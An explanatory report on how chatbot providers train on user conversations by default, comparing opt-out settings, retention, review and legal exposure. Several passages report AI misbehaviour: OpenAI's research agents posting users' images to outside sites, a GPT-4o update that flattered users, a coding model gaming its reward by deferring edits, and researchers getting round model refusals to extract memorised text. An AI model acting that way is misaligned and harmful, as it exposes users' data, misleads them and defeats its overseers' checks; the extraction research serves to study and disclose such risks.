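# Default settings and consent in AI training on user conversations

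## How conversations become training data and what a default is

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text. Much of that text comes from the public internet, and some comes from people's conversations with the chatbots. Suppose an employee of an accounting firm opens a personal account with one of these services, pastes in part of a client's draft accounts and asks how to word a question about a doubtful loan. The company keeps the conversation, and on most personal accounts it may train a later model on it unless the user has turned a setting off. If she has never opened the settings page, has she agreed to training?

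Companies often write as if users who leave a default setting on have chosen it. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, trains on the work of individuals who use its Copilot coding assistant unless they object, yet it thanks those who "choose to help us improve our models". When OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its AI agents had accidentally put ChatGPT users' images online, it described the people affected as users who had agreed to training, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026). Some of them may have decided to allow training, while others may only have left the default setting unchanged.

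### Defaults, choices and plans

The training setting is the account control that determines whether the company may train on a user's conversations. Its default is the option that applies if the user does nothing. Training is on by default under an opt-out rule and off by default under an opt-in rule.

Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on individual Copilot users' prompts, outputs and code snippets unless they opt out in their settings. OpenAI's API, which software developers use to send requests to its models, is opt-in. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on API data unless the customer explicitly agrees, and customers can manage that sharing for a single project or the whole organisation.

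There is also active choice, where the user must pick yes or no and neither is selected beforehand. A mandatory screen still has a default if its switch is already set to "on", since a person can click through without changing it. In 2025 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, told existing users that they had to make a selection on the training setting by 8 October to keep using the service, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) described opting out as toggling a control off, which suggests that the switch was already on.

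Most of these arrangements rest on an older approach to privacy called notice and consent. The company publishes its practices, usually in a privacy policy, and treats a click or continued use as agreement. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out that this leaves consumers to investigate the company's practices and decide whether to use the service. They read the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some offered no way to opt out.

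The type of account matters as much as the setting. A consumer plan belongs to an individual, even if it is a paid plan. A business plan runs under an organisation's contract with the provider, and training is usually off by default rather than on. If the accountant had typed her question into an account that her firm provided, the business default would probably have applied. Some employers have written this distinction into policy. WSU's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* requires staff at Washington State University to use only the university's business licences for its code, and allows a personal plan only with training disabled and written approval in advance.

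### From message to model

A provider logs conversations before any are used for training, and the training setting does not stop this logging. The provider has to process a message to answer it, and it also keeps records to catch abuse. These records include much more than the typed question. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* counts the entire related conversation, along with any content in it, as possible training material. Raw content from files that Claude reads through a connected service such as Google Drive is excluded unless the user copies it into the chat, as the accountant did with her client's figures.

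The provider then stores the conversation for a period that can depend on the training setting. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. Microsoft, whose consumer chatbot is also called Copilot, normally keeps them for 18 months.

The setting takes effect at the selection step, when the provider leaves out accounts with training off and the temporary or incognito chats that most services offer. The provider may still include some of the excluded conversations under exceptions. For example, someone who has opted out of training on ChatGPT and then clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply may send the whole conversation to training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a figure in these help pages for the share of eligible chats that training uses. The share may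 be small, because raw chat logs are messy and researchers who work with them discard much of the data.

Next the company tries to remove personal details. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that software separates the chat from the user's ID, such as an email address, and that other tools filter or obscure sensitive data. Microsoft says it removes details including names, phone numbers, physical addresses and sensitive personal data, and blurs faces in images. These measures work better for a conversation that is sensitive because of who wrote it than for one like the accountant's. Even without her name and the client's, a description of an unusual loan between two related companies may still be recognisable to anyone in that trade. None of the companies reports how often its filters miss something.

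People may read the conversation too. At Google, reviewers judge whether a reply was poor, inaccurate or harmful and write a better one, which helps train later models. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to view content to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. They may also view it for support, legal matters and abuse investigations, even if the user has opted out. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI warn users not to enter confidential or sensitive information that they would not want reviewed or used.

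The last step is training. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model that has to complete the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early guesses are close to random. After each attempt, the training program adjusts the weights slightly so that the model is more likely to choose a word that fits, and it repeats this across millions of sentences. Conversations tend to be most useful in a later stage called post-training, when developers adjust a model that already writes fluently so that it answers people well.

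The companies do not publish the details of how they turn a chat into a lesson, but academic work shows one way to do it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, take a reply that a user has already responded to and run the model over it twice, once with the conversation up to that point and once with the user's next message added. For each word of the reply they then compute a score:

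score = log [ P(word | conversation, next message) / P(word | conversation) ]

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier words of the reply. Training reinforces a word if the next message makes it more probable (a positive score) and discourages it if the message makes it less probable (a negative score). In the paper's example, a user asks for a plain yes or no on whether water is wet, the model adds a needless clause, and the user complains. The complaint makes the clause less probable, so the model learns to drop it.

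This method needs users who respond to the model's answers, but it doesn't need ratings or paid annotators. This is awkward for professional information, because users' corrections often contain confidential details. If the accountant had replied that the borrower was in fact the director's brother, that reply would have been the most useful part of the conversation for training and the part her client would least want to share.

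### Where a user can still withdraw

Before typing anything, the accountant can keep her chat out of training by turning the setting off or opening a temporary chat. After that, her options narrow at a rate that depends on the provider. If she turns training off at Anthropic, the company also stops using her older stored chats in future training runs, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. OpenAI and Microsoft promise to exclude new or future conversations. She can also delete the chat. Anthropic will not use a deleted conversation for future training, and OpenAI removes one from its systems within 30 days, unless it must keep the chat for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified it and separated it from her account.

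That last exception matters because cutting the link between a chat and its author protects the author, but the company can then no longer find the chat if she changes her mind. Google likewise keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user has deleted her activity.

Withdrawing consent does not affect training that has already begun. Anthropic says a user's data stays in those training runs and in models already trained. Each conversation changes an enormous number of the model's weights by tiny amounts, and other examples change the same weights before and after, so the finished model holds no separate record of the conversation that an engineer could find and erase. (Models can still memorise and repeat fragments of their training data, which is a separate problem.) The sure remedy is to train the model again without the conversation, and no company will do that for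 one user. King and colleagues note that when the US Federal Trade Commission acted against three companies that had trained AI systems on personal information, it ordered them to delete the algorithms as well as the data.

A user who discovers the setting after a year can protect future conversations and perhaps some stored ones, but she cannot take back those already used to train a model.

### Why companies want real conversations

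OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* lists accuracy, general capabilities and safety as its reasons for training on chats. Anthropic similarly expects future models to get better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and its systems for detecting harmful content to become more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. Microsoft adds that varied conversations help its models with regional languages and cultural references. These benefits are plausible, but the companies give no figures for them.

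In the year before its policy change, GitHub had begun training on interaction data from Microsoft employees, and it reported "meaningful improvements, including increased acceptance rates in multiple languages". An acceptance rate is the share of the assistant's suggestions that programmers keep. GitHub's statement doesn't specify how large the increase was, which languages it covered, how much employee data the company used or what it compared the new models with.

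In a November 2025 post, GitHub described training a model to predict a programmer's next edit. Its engineers first trained on finished code changes from inside the company, but the result did worse than an off-the-shelf model because finished changes don't include the false starts and abandoned edits programmers make as they work. The engineers then recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers, and the model trained on those sessions beat the off-the-shelf ones. They also found that a smaller, carefully chosen set of sessions produced better models than a larger, less curated one.

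The same post reports that acceptance rates rose 26.5 percent with the November release. That release also changed the prompts, the data filtering and the underlying architecture, so the increase cannot be credited to user data. It also showed programmers 24.5 percent fewer suggestions. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about 4 or 5 percent fewer suggestions in total. That may still be an improvement, since programmers also hid suggestions less often, but a higher acceptance rate does not prove it by itself.

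Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own AI model, trains the model on live use and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, argues for this approach on the grounds that a developer can simulate a computer quite faithfully but cannot simulate the person using it. A controlled comparison on real users found modest gains, with the model's edits remaining in the code 2.28 percent more often and dissatisfied replies falling 3.13 percent.

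Academic studies have also found gains from training on user conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which scores a model by how often a judge prefers its answers to a reference model's, one model rose from 37.9 to 46.1 percent and another from 49.3 to 51.9. However, the first model's score on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) help explain why such data is useful. They sorted the user messages in WildChat and found that 26.5 percent refined a request or gave feedback on a reply. After the fifth turn, the share was 83 percent. The requests were also more varied than those in two widely used sets of paid annotations, though only slightly so for one of the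 sets. They stress that the data is noisy and must be filtered.

User feedback can also make a model worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes a failed update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, to a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and the updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI withdrew it within days. Cursor's model learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because the scoring never penalised code it had not written.

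Real conversations have value, so a company has a fair reason to want them. But the companies have not measured how much of that value depends on the default. GitHub trained its editing model on data from volunteers, and WildChat's contributors opted in to sharing their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI have not compared a model trained on conversations from people who opted in with one trained on conversations from everyone who did not opt out. They also don't estimate how much worse a model would be without chats like the accountant's.

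## What the training setting does at each provider

Most major chatbots train on personal conversations by default, according to Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026), a guide to opting out. ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot let users turn training off, but the setting covers different things at each company. The table gives the terms OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub published for these services. Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI come later in the section because the most detailed comparison of them dates from May 2025.

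| | ChatGPT | Claude | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | November 2026 | March 2026, still current in October | In force since 24 April 2026 |
| Default on personal plans | On (Free, Plus, Pro) | On (Free, Pro, Max) | On (Free, Pro, Pro+) |
| Switch | "Improve the model for everyone", in Settings under Data controls | "Help Improve our AI models", in Settings under Privacy | In settings under "Privacy" |
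| Retention period | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off | Not given in the announcement |
| Exceptions after opting out | Chats the user rates; some security work | Chats the user rates; chats that safety software flags | None announced |
| Business plans | Off by default | Outside the 2025 change to training | Outside the 2026 change to training |

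### ChatGPT

OpenAI may train on conversations from a personal account until the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone". According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, a signed-in user's choice applies across the website and the phone apps. When someone uses ChatGPT without signing in, only the browser stores the choice, so opting out in an office browser does not opt them out on their phone. Turning the setting off does not delete old chats, and archiving a chat does not affect whether OpenAI may train on it.

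OpenAI also accepts opt-outs through its online privacy portal, where users click "do not train on my content". In September 2026 a developer argued in a widely shared thread that having two routes made it look as if the in-app switch might not be enough. Sottiaux, replying for OpenAI, called this "flatly false" and said the company respects the choice wherever a user makes it. The AI Downside, an anonymous blog that collects criticisms of AI, describes the exchange in *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026). The blogger checked OpenAI's documentation and agreed with Sottiaux that either route is sufficient.

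Some ChatGPT features, including voice mode and Codex, have their own training controls. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and it works inside an environment that can hold a project's code and files. Opting out through the ChatGPT switch or the portal keeps new Codex tasks out of training, but neither changes a separate setting called "Include environments", which controls whether OpenAI may train on additional context from the environment. A programmer who wants to keep a client's code out of training has to check both the general opt-out and this setting.

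OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations, and the company does not say whether that includes new messages in an old chat. If the accountant began a chat in June, opted out in July and had a follow-up question in August, she would be safer asking it in a new chat and deleting the old one.

ChatGPT's Temporary Chat keeps a conversation out of training whatever the account's setting, although OpenAI may store a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves the chat, it becomes a regular chat and follows the account's settings. An accountant who saves a chat to keep one useful answer while the training switch is on therefore makes the whole exchange, including the client's figures, eligible for training. Temporary chats can draw on what ChatGPT remembers from earlier conversations unless the user turns personalisation off at the start.

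Rating an answer can release the whole conversation for training even after a user opts out, and users are more likely to trigger this exception by accident than any other. It's reasonable for OpenAI to want some context, since a rating means little without the answer it refers to. But a person who clicks thumbs up because a paragraph is well worded may have no idea that she is also releasing the loan details she shared twenty minutes earlier.

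According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT*, a guide from August 2026, a rating was the only documented way for a complete chat to reach training after an opt-out. OpenAI now documents another. During sessions of Daybreak, one of its Trusted Access programmes for more sensitive work, it may use content from a personal account to improve its models even when the training setting is off. OpenAI says it does this to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. That is a legitimate aim, but a security consultant who uses Daybreak on a personal account could expose highly sensitive information about a client's weaknesses.

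The Notebookcheck guide also lists conversations with OpenAI's support staff, along with ratings, as an exception to the training setting. That appears to be a mistake, since OpenAI trains on those conversations only if the user has the setting on.

Providers also treat connected apps such as Gmail and Google Drive differently. Notebookcheck reports that, on personal plans, OpenAI may train on information from these apps while the switch is on, whereas Anthropic excludes their raw content. If the accountant had linked her Google Drive instead of pasting in the draft accounts, Anthropic would have kept the raw file out of training, while OpenAI might have used information from it.

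### Reports that the switch turned itself back on

On 9 and 10 September 2026, users of the discussion site Hacker News reported that ChatGPT's training switch had turned itself back on. The person who started the thread had turned it off and "made a careful note of when I did it". The AI Downside quotes another user who had opted out the previous week and found the switch on again that morning. A third found it on after resubscribing and updating the app. Several others, notably in the EU, said theirs had stayed off for months or years. An OpenAI employee replied that the company takes "painstaking care" to respect people's privacy, but did not explain the reports.

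These accounts cannot show how often this happens, or whether it happens at all. People who find a setting changed have more reason to post than people whose setting stayed the same, and some may have misremembered what they did. The blogger suggests that some app updates or subscription changes may reset the setting, and found no evidence that OpenAI was turning it back on deliberately.

OpenAI's documentation suggests more ordinary explanations for some cases. A person who opted out while signed out would have saved the choice only in that browser, and after signing in would presumably see the account's separate setting. Someone might also have changed the voice or Codex control and later looked at the main one. These explanations don't fit everyone, since the user who kept a note had turned the same setting off more than once.

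OpenAI is in the best position to settle the question, because it could check whether accounts changed from off to on without a user's action. It could also show each user when the setting last changed. The date matters because an opt-out protects only new conversations. If a switch did revert in June and the user noticed in September, three months of conversations could have been used for training. OpenAI might also count her as having allowed training, although she had refused.

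### Claude

Claude's switch has the same basic function, and it also covers sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on personal accounts. Anthropic moved from opt-in to opt-out in the autumn of 2025. According to Anthropic, when a user allows training, the five-year retention period applies to new and resumed chats. A follow-up question in an old conversation can therefore bring it under the longer period.

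Anthropic also handles ratings separately from the training setting. When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. For users with training off, a rating can extend retention from 30 days to as long as five years.

The other exception is for safety. If Anthropic's software flags a conversation for review, the company may use it to detect breaches of its rules and to train the models that its safety team uses. Anthropic says this applies even when the training setting is off. This use is narrower than improving Claude in general, and a company has good reason to learn from attempts at misuse. But unlike rating a reply, having a conversation flagged is not the user's choice, and no setting lets her opt out of this use.

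### GitHub's change in April 2026

In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub gave individual users 30 days' notice that it would train on their Copilot data. The change applied to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans.

Copilot works inside the editor where a programmer writes code, so GitHub can collect much more than typed questions. According to GitHub, it may use:

- the prompts and code snippets that a user sends to Copilot
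- the suggestions that she accepts or changes
- the code around her cursor, and the comments and documentation she writes
- file names, the structure of the repository (the store that holds a project's code) and how she moves around it
- her use of Copilot's features and her ratings of its suggestions

GitHub may share this data with affiliated companies, including Microsoft, but says it will not share it with outside AI model providers.

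GitHub says it does not train on the content of private repositories "at rest", a phrase it says it chose deliberately. Copilot has to read parts of a private repository while its owner is working in it, and GitHub may train on those parts unless the owner opts out. A freelance developer who uses a personal Copilot plan to work in a private repository containing a client's unreleased program could therefore be contributing pieces of that program to training.

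Users who had already turned off a setting that let GitHub collect this data for product improvements stayed opted out of training. This was sensible, since someone who objected to the older use would probably object to the newer one. Users who had never changed the setting had let GitHub collect their data to improve its products, and after 24 April, leaving it unchanged also let GitHub use the data to train AI models.

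The company also excludes repositories that an enterprise owns. Because this depends on who owns the repository, such code should stay out of training even when an employee works on it through a personal plan. The exclusion would not seem to help the freelancer if she keeps her client's program under her own account. Ratings pose less risk to users who opt out than they do at OpenAI or Anthropic. GitHub collects ratings as training data, but it excludes the interaction data of these users and announces no exception for ratings.

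### Business plans

OpenAI's opt-in rule for its API also covers ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI says API customers can share data by giving feedback in the Playground, its tool for trying out models. Employers who want to keep data out of training should therefore tell staff that rating responses may share data, even on business accounts.

A provider may still store conversations when training is off. Some organisations have arranged "zero data retention" with Anthropic, under which the company does not normally keep their prompts and outputs. In June 2026 Anthropic made an exception for its Mythos-class models, which are among its most capable. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days for safety purposes on every platform that offers these models. The change did not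 affect consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept their data for safety purposes.

Anthropic later relaxed the rule. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that enterprise customers have been able to keep the prompts and responses on their own servers since November. The dispute was about storage, not the training default. A firm that has promised a client that no outside company will store the client's documents needs to check both the storage policy and the training setting.

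### The Stanford study

The most systematic comparison of the big American developers is the Stanford study by King and colleagues. They chose six companies because all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group on AI safety. By some estimates, these companies hold nearly 90 percent of the US chatbot market. The study did not cover xAI, which makes Grok, and Grok's settings can't be inferred from the other companies' practices.

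For each company, the researchers began with the main privacy policy and followed its links to other policies that covered the chatbot. They then opened a new account and collected the documents that the company linked during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. This produced 28 documents. The researchers labelled passages by hand, using categories drawn mainly from the California Consumer Privacy Act, and a second team member checked each person's labels. They did not use language models for this work because they were worried about errors.

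The researchers' main finding was that all six companies appeared to train on chats by default, but the evidence for this is weaker for Amazon than for the others. Amazon's privacy policies did not address AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot, Nova, that Amazon might retain users' interactions to improve its AI models. Their summary table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified".

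The researchers also found that a company's main privacy policy was rarely enough to understand what it did with chats, because nearly every company disclosed some practices only in secondary documents. For OpenAI, they had to read the privacy policy, a data processing addendum and four help pages.

The table below gives the findings for the three chatbots missing from the first table. The entries date from May 2025, except Microsoft's retention period, which is current.

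| | Gemini | Microsoft Copilot | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on personal plans | On | On | On |
| Opt-out | Unclear | Available | No clear route |
| Retention period | 18 months, or 3 or 36 if the user chooses; 3 years for chats that people review | 18 months | No fixed limit |
| Training on uploaded documents | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training on teenagers' chats | Only if they opt in | No | Probably, by default |

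The paper is inconsistent about whether Gemini users can opt out of training. According to the text, Google did not share a clear way to opt out, but the summary table records one. Google may also train on images according to the text, but not according to a table. These look like slips in a complicated coding exercise and don't affect the main finding, but they make the paper a poor guide to any single table entry. The paper doesn't break down its findings on business customers by company, but it reports that developers typically left enterprise data out of training.

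A study of policies also cannot show what companies actually do. In most of the documents, the company says it "may" use chats, and King and colleagues argue that readers should assume it does unless it explicitly rules this out. That is a prudent assumption for someone deciding what to type, but it is weaker as evidence, because lawyers often reserve rights that a company rarely or never uses. Policies may also omit protections. Only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal details from chats before training, but King and colleagues acknowledge that other companies may have done so without disclosing it in the documents they read.

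Several of the policies have changed since May 2025. The authors accounted for Anthropic's move to opt-out before publication, although one footnote wrongly describes it as a move to opt-in. GitHub, which was not in the sample, adopted the same default seven months after Anthropic's took effect. In the summer of 2026, Google said it would extend training beyond its chatbot to photos and other material that people upload through Search, unless they opt out, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*.

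Some companies have also given users more control. The study found that OpenAI probably trained on teenagers' chats by default, and OpenAI now lets a parent or guardian manage the training setting on a linked teen account. Meta has begun rolling out an "Incognito Chat" mode, in which its servers process a question to answer it and then store nothing.

Outside that mode, Meta says it can use conversations with Meta AI to personalise content and advertising across its services, though it does not use conversations about topics such as health, politics and religion to personalise ads. Axios argues that this kind of use now matters more than training. Both matter to someone handling a client's information, but a training setting does not control personalisation.

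## What can happen to a conversation once training is allowed

If training is on by default and a user leaves it on, the company can copy their conversations out of their account and into the data it trains models on. That copy can leak, and a model can learn parts of it and repeat them to strangers. Other harms can happen to any stored chat, even if training is off. A court can order the company to keep the chat, and a thief with the user's password can read it. Staff also read some chats to improve models and others to investigate abuse, and the abuse reviews can happen even when training is off.

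Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on AI privacy has focused too much on a few of these harms. They sorted 1,322 papers from the past decade and found that 92 percent dealt with memorisation of training data or cryptographic protection of chats. That figure measures what researchers study, which may have little to do with how often people are harmed. Still, the most serious leak of training data from ChatGPT users so far did not involve memorisation.

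### The images that OpenAI's agents posted

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data, including images that people had put into ChatGPT, to outside services. The agents had uploaded the images to image-hosting sites at unlisted links, so a stranger would normally have needed the exact address to open one.

OpenAI gave the number as 53. Most news outlets took this to mean 53 images, but The Brussels Times reported that it was unclear whether the figure counted images or users, who might each have uploaded several images.

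The agents could reach the images because OpenAI had made them available for training. According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, the images came from users whose data was eligible because they had not opted out. OpenAI excludes business data unless an administrator opts in. If the accountant had uploaded a photo of a page from her client's ledger through her firm's business account, it should not have been in this data, but it could have been if she had used her personal account and left the default setting unchanged.

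OpenAI had tried to make the images anonymous. The company first removes account details and then runs a version of its Privacy Filter, which strips out names, contact details and account numbers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*). Faces are not on that list, whereas Microsoft says it blurs them. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that personal details may survive the process, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*.

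OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them. Geo News' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026) reports that the company also did not answer when the news agency AFP asked whether any contained sensitive data. OpenAI said the incidents happened before it strengthened the security of its research environment in August.

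By the time of the disclosure, the hosting companies had helped OpenAI remove most of the images, and work on the rest was continuing. OpenAI had also notified dozens of organisations whose websites or services its agents may have affected in other incidents. The people who uploaded the images appear to have had no notice beyond the public announcement. OpenAI says it cannot link the images to user accounts, so it presumably could not have written to their owners.

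Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how likely this was to happen to any one user, because the company has not said how many images its training data holds. The chance was surely tiny, since 53 is a very small number for a service of ChatGPT's size. But the count could rise, because OpenAI expects its review of past agent activity to take months. Mills calls this the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data, and a single case is a poor basis for predicting future ones.

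### How a model memorises text

A leak of this kind is no longer possible once the company deletes its training files, but whatever the model has memorised remains for as long as the model exists. Training makes the correct next word more probable, and a model usually does this best by learning general patterns, such as how English sentences are structured or how a balance sheet is laid out. If a passage appears often enough, though, the model may learn the passage itself. Someone who supplies the first few words or asks the right question may then get the model to reproduce it, which researchers call extraction.

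In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. A model is therefore much less likely to reproduce a loan that the accountant mentions in a single chat than a standard letter that hundreds of her colleagues paste into theirs. Developers usually remove duplicates before training, which lowers the risk for the letter too.

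Models can memorise even rare text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some of the memorised sequences came from a single document, although they were often repeated within it. A long conversation that repeats a client's name and account number a dozen times is more like those documents than one that mentions them in passing.

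### What researchers have extracted from commercial models

Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for private or copyrighted text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether this prevents people from extracting training data, using the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023. They found an odd instruction that pushed the model out of its usual conversational behaviour, after which it sometimes produced long runs of unrelated text. To check whether this text came from training data, they searched for exact matches in several terabytes of public web text.

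Researchers used about $200 worth of queries to recover more than 10,000 distinct passages that an OpenAI model had memorised word for word from its training data. About 17 percent of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information, such as names and contact details. That percentage comes from a deliberate attack, and an ordinary user would see such text far less often. The researchers told OpenAI about the weakness before publishing.

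Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, ran a more targeted test on four commercial models from 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. If it did, they kept asking for more, then measured how much of the book it had reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 percent from Grok 3 without having to get around any refusals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. Once the researchers got around these refusals, Claude reproduced 95.8 percent of the novel, while GPT-4.1 soon stopped after reproducing only 4 percent.

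These experiments show that commercial models have memorized long passages of their training text and that refusals do not reliably stop them from reproducing it. They tell us much less about a rare fact in a private chat. Harry Potter is one of the most copied books on the internet, so the model had been trained on its sentences many times. The researchers also knew the opening lines. A competitor who wanted to learn about the accountant's client could not quote from her chat, though he might know the client's name and ask about its loans.

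Both teams could also look up the text they worked with, which outsiders cannot do with users' chats. If a model wrote that a certain director had lent money to his brother, only the provider could tell whether it was repeating a conversation or making the story up. The provider could test for such repetition by planting invented facts in some training chats and then trying to get the model to repeat them. No provider has published a rate of repetition for its users' conversations.

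*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that models readily reproduce examples from post-training, which is closer to the stage at which companies use chats. The study compared meanings as well as wording, because a search for near-identical strings would have missed, on a conservative estimate, nine-tenths of the examples recovered. If chats behave the same way, a client's story could come back in different words and escape a filter that looks for exact copies. However, the data studied were things like mathematics problems and instructions, which follow common templates. A one-off account of a family loan has no such template, so a model may be less likely to reproduce it.

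The risk that a model repeats the accountant's single question to someone who can use it therefore looks low, though nobody can quantify it. The risk is higher for text that many people paste and for details repeated within long chats. According to its *Privacy Designed With Intelligence*, OpenAI accepts requests to remove verifiable personal data from its models' outputs, but a client whose name appears in a stranger's chat will probably never know to make one.

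### When people read the conversation

Human review is more common than a leak. At OpenAI, opting out of training stops staff from reading chats to improve models, but they may still read them for other purposes, such as abuse investigations.

Automated classifiers flag chats that may break the provider's rules. Mireshghallah and Li collected the terms that applied to flagged material in 2025. Anthropic could keep flagged prompts and replies for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. OpenAI could keep flagged content for longer than its usual 30 days. At xAI, staff could see even Grok's "private" conversations for moderation. Mireshghallah and Li object that users cannot tell what will trigger a flag.

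That complaint is fair, but an opt-out from abuse checks would be hard to defend because people planning fraud would be the first to use it. The checks affect some professionals more than others. An accountant's question about the wording of a loan note is unlikely to attract attention, but a classifier might well flag a forensic accountant who pastes in a suspect's messages and asks how the money was laundered. Her material is also more sensitive.

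The companies do not publish how many chats human reviewers read. Given the volume of conversations, it can only be a small fraction. Reviewers usually work under confidentiality terms, so their reading a chat is less serious than a public leak. But if a user has promised a client that nobody else will see the client's papers, one contractor reading them may already break that promise.

### The court order of 2025

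In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing the company for copyright infringement, wanted evidence of users getting news articles through the chatbot, and deleted chats might have contained it.

The order covered consumer accounts and most customers of OpenAI's API. It mattered most for deleted and temporary chats, which OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days. It did not cover enterprise and education accounts or API customers with zero-data-retention agreements, but it did cover ChatGPT Team, a plan for smaller businesses on which training was off by default.

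The judge was concerned with whether OpenAI held records that might be evidence. Users' training choices did not affect this, because OpenAI held records for people who had opted out of training as well as for those who had not.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats under the order ended on 26 September 2025. The company went back to its normal deletion schedule, although it kept the material it had already set aside. Mireshghallah and Li concluded that ChatGPT's consumer users could not actually delete their data, but they were writing while the order was in force, and their conclusion is no longer true.

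In November 2025 the magistrate judge then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names helps less with professional information, as with the accountant's two related companies, and users would not want lawyers for the other side to read it. Typing legally privileged material into a chatbot may also weaken the claim to privilege.

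If a consumer deleted a chat during those months, it was almost certainly preserved. The publishers' lawyers were very unlikely to receive any particular conversation, because 20 million is a small share of what ChatGPT handles. No one knows how often courts will make such orders. Mireshghallah and Li argue that the same thing could happen to any provider, and they are right that nothing about the order was specific to OpenAI's product. But this has been only one case, and the judge lifted the broad duty within five months.

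Opting out does not prevent such an order, but it can reduce the amount of data the order covers. Anthropic keeps conversations longer when the training setting is on, so a steady user who leaves it on could eventually have about 60 times as much history in storage as one who turns it off. OpenAI's retention period does not depend on the setting.

### Stolen accounts and shared links

The largest exposures on record are unrelated to training. Mireshghallah and Li note that more than 225,000 sets of OpenAI login details had appeared on criminal marketplaces. Malware on users' own computers had collected such details, so the figure is not evidence of a break-in at OpenAI, and it does not measure how many buyers logged in and read the chats. Anyone who logged in could read every conversation still in the account, with the owner's name attached.

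Shared links, which chatbot users create so that someone else can read a conversation, have exposed conversations more directly. In late July 2025, researchers found that search engines had indexed thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations, some with sensitive personal and business information, according to BeyondMachines' *ChatGPT shared conversations indexed by search engines*. Mireshghallah and Li report that public links exposed more than 370,000 Grok conversations.

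These figures are much larger than the 53 in OpenAI's disclosure, but the owners of the shared conversations had chosen to show them to somebody, and many presumably contained nothing private. The accountant can reduce her risk by deleting chats she no longer needs, protecting her account with a second login step, and sending a colleague the useful paragraph instead of a link to the whole conversation.

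## How much a default decides

Opting out of training reduces some of these risks, so it matters how many people would change the default setting. Psychologists and economists have measured this for organ donation, pensions, insurance and marketing emails. Their results do not give a figure for chatbots, but they show how strong a default can be. They also offer a way to estimate what people who never changed a setting would have chosen if asked.

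### Why people keep the preselected option

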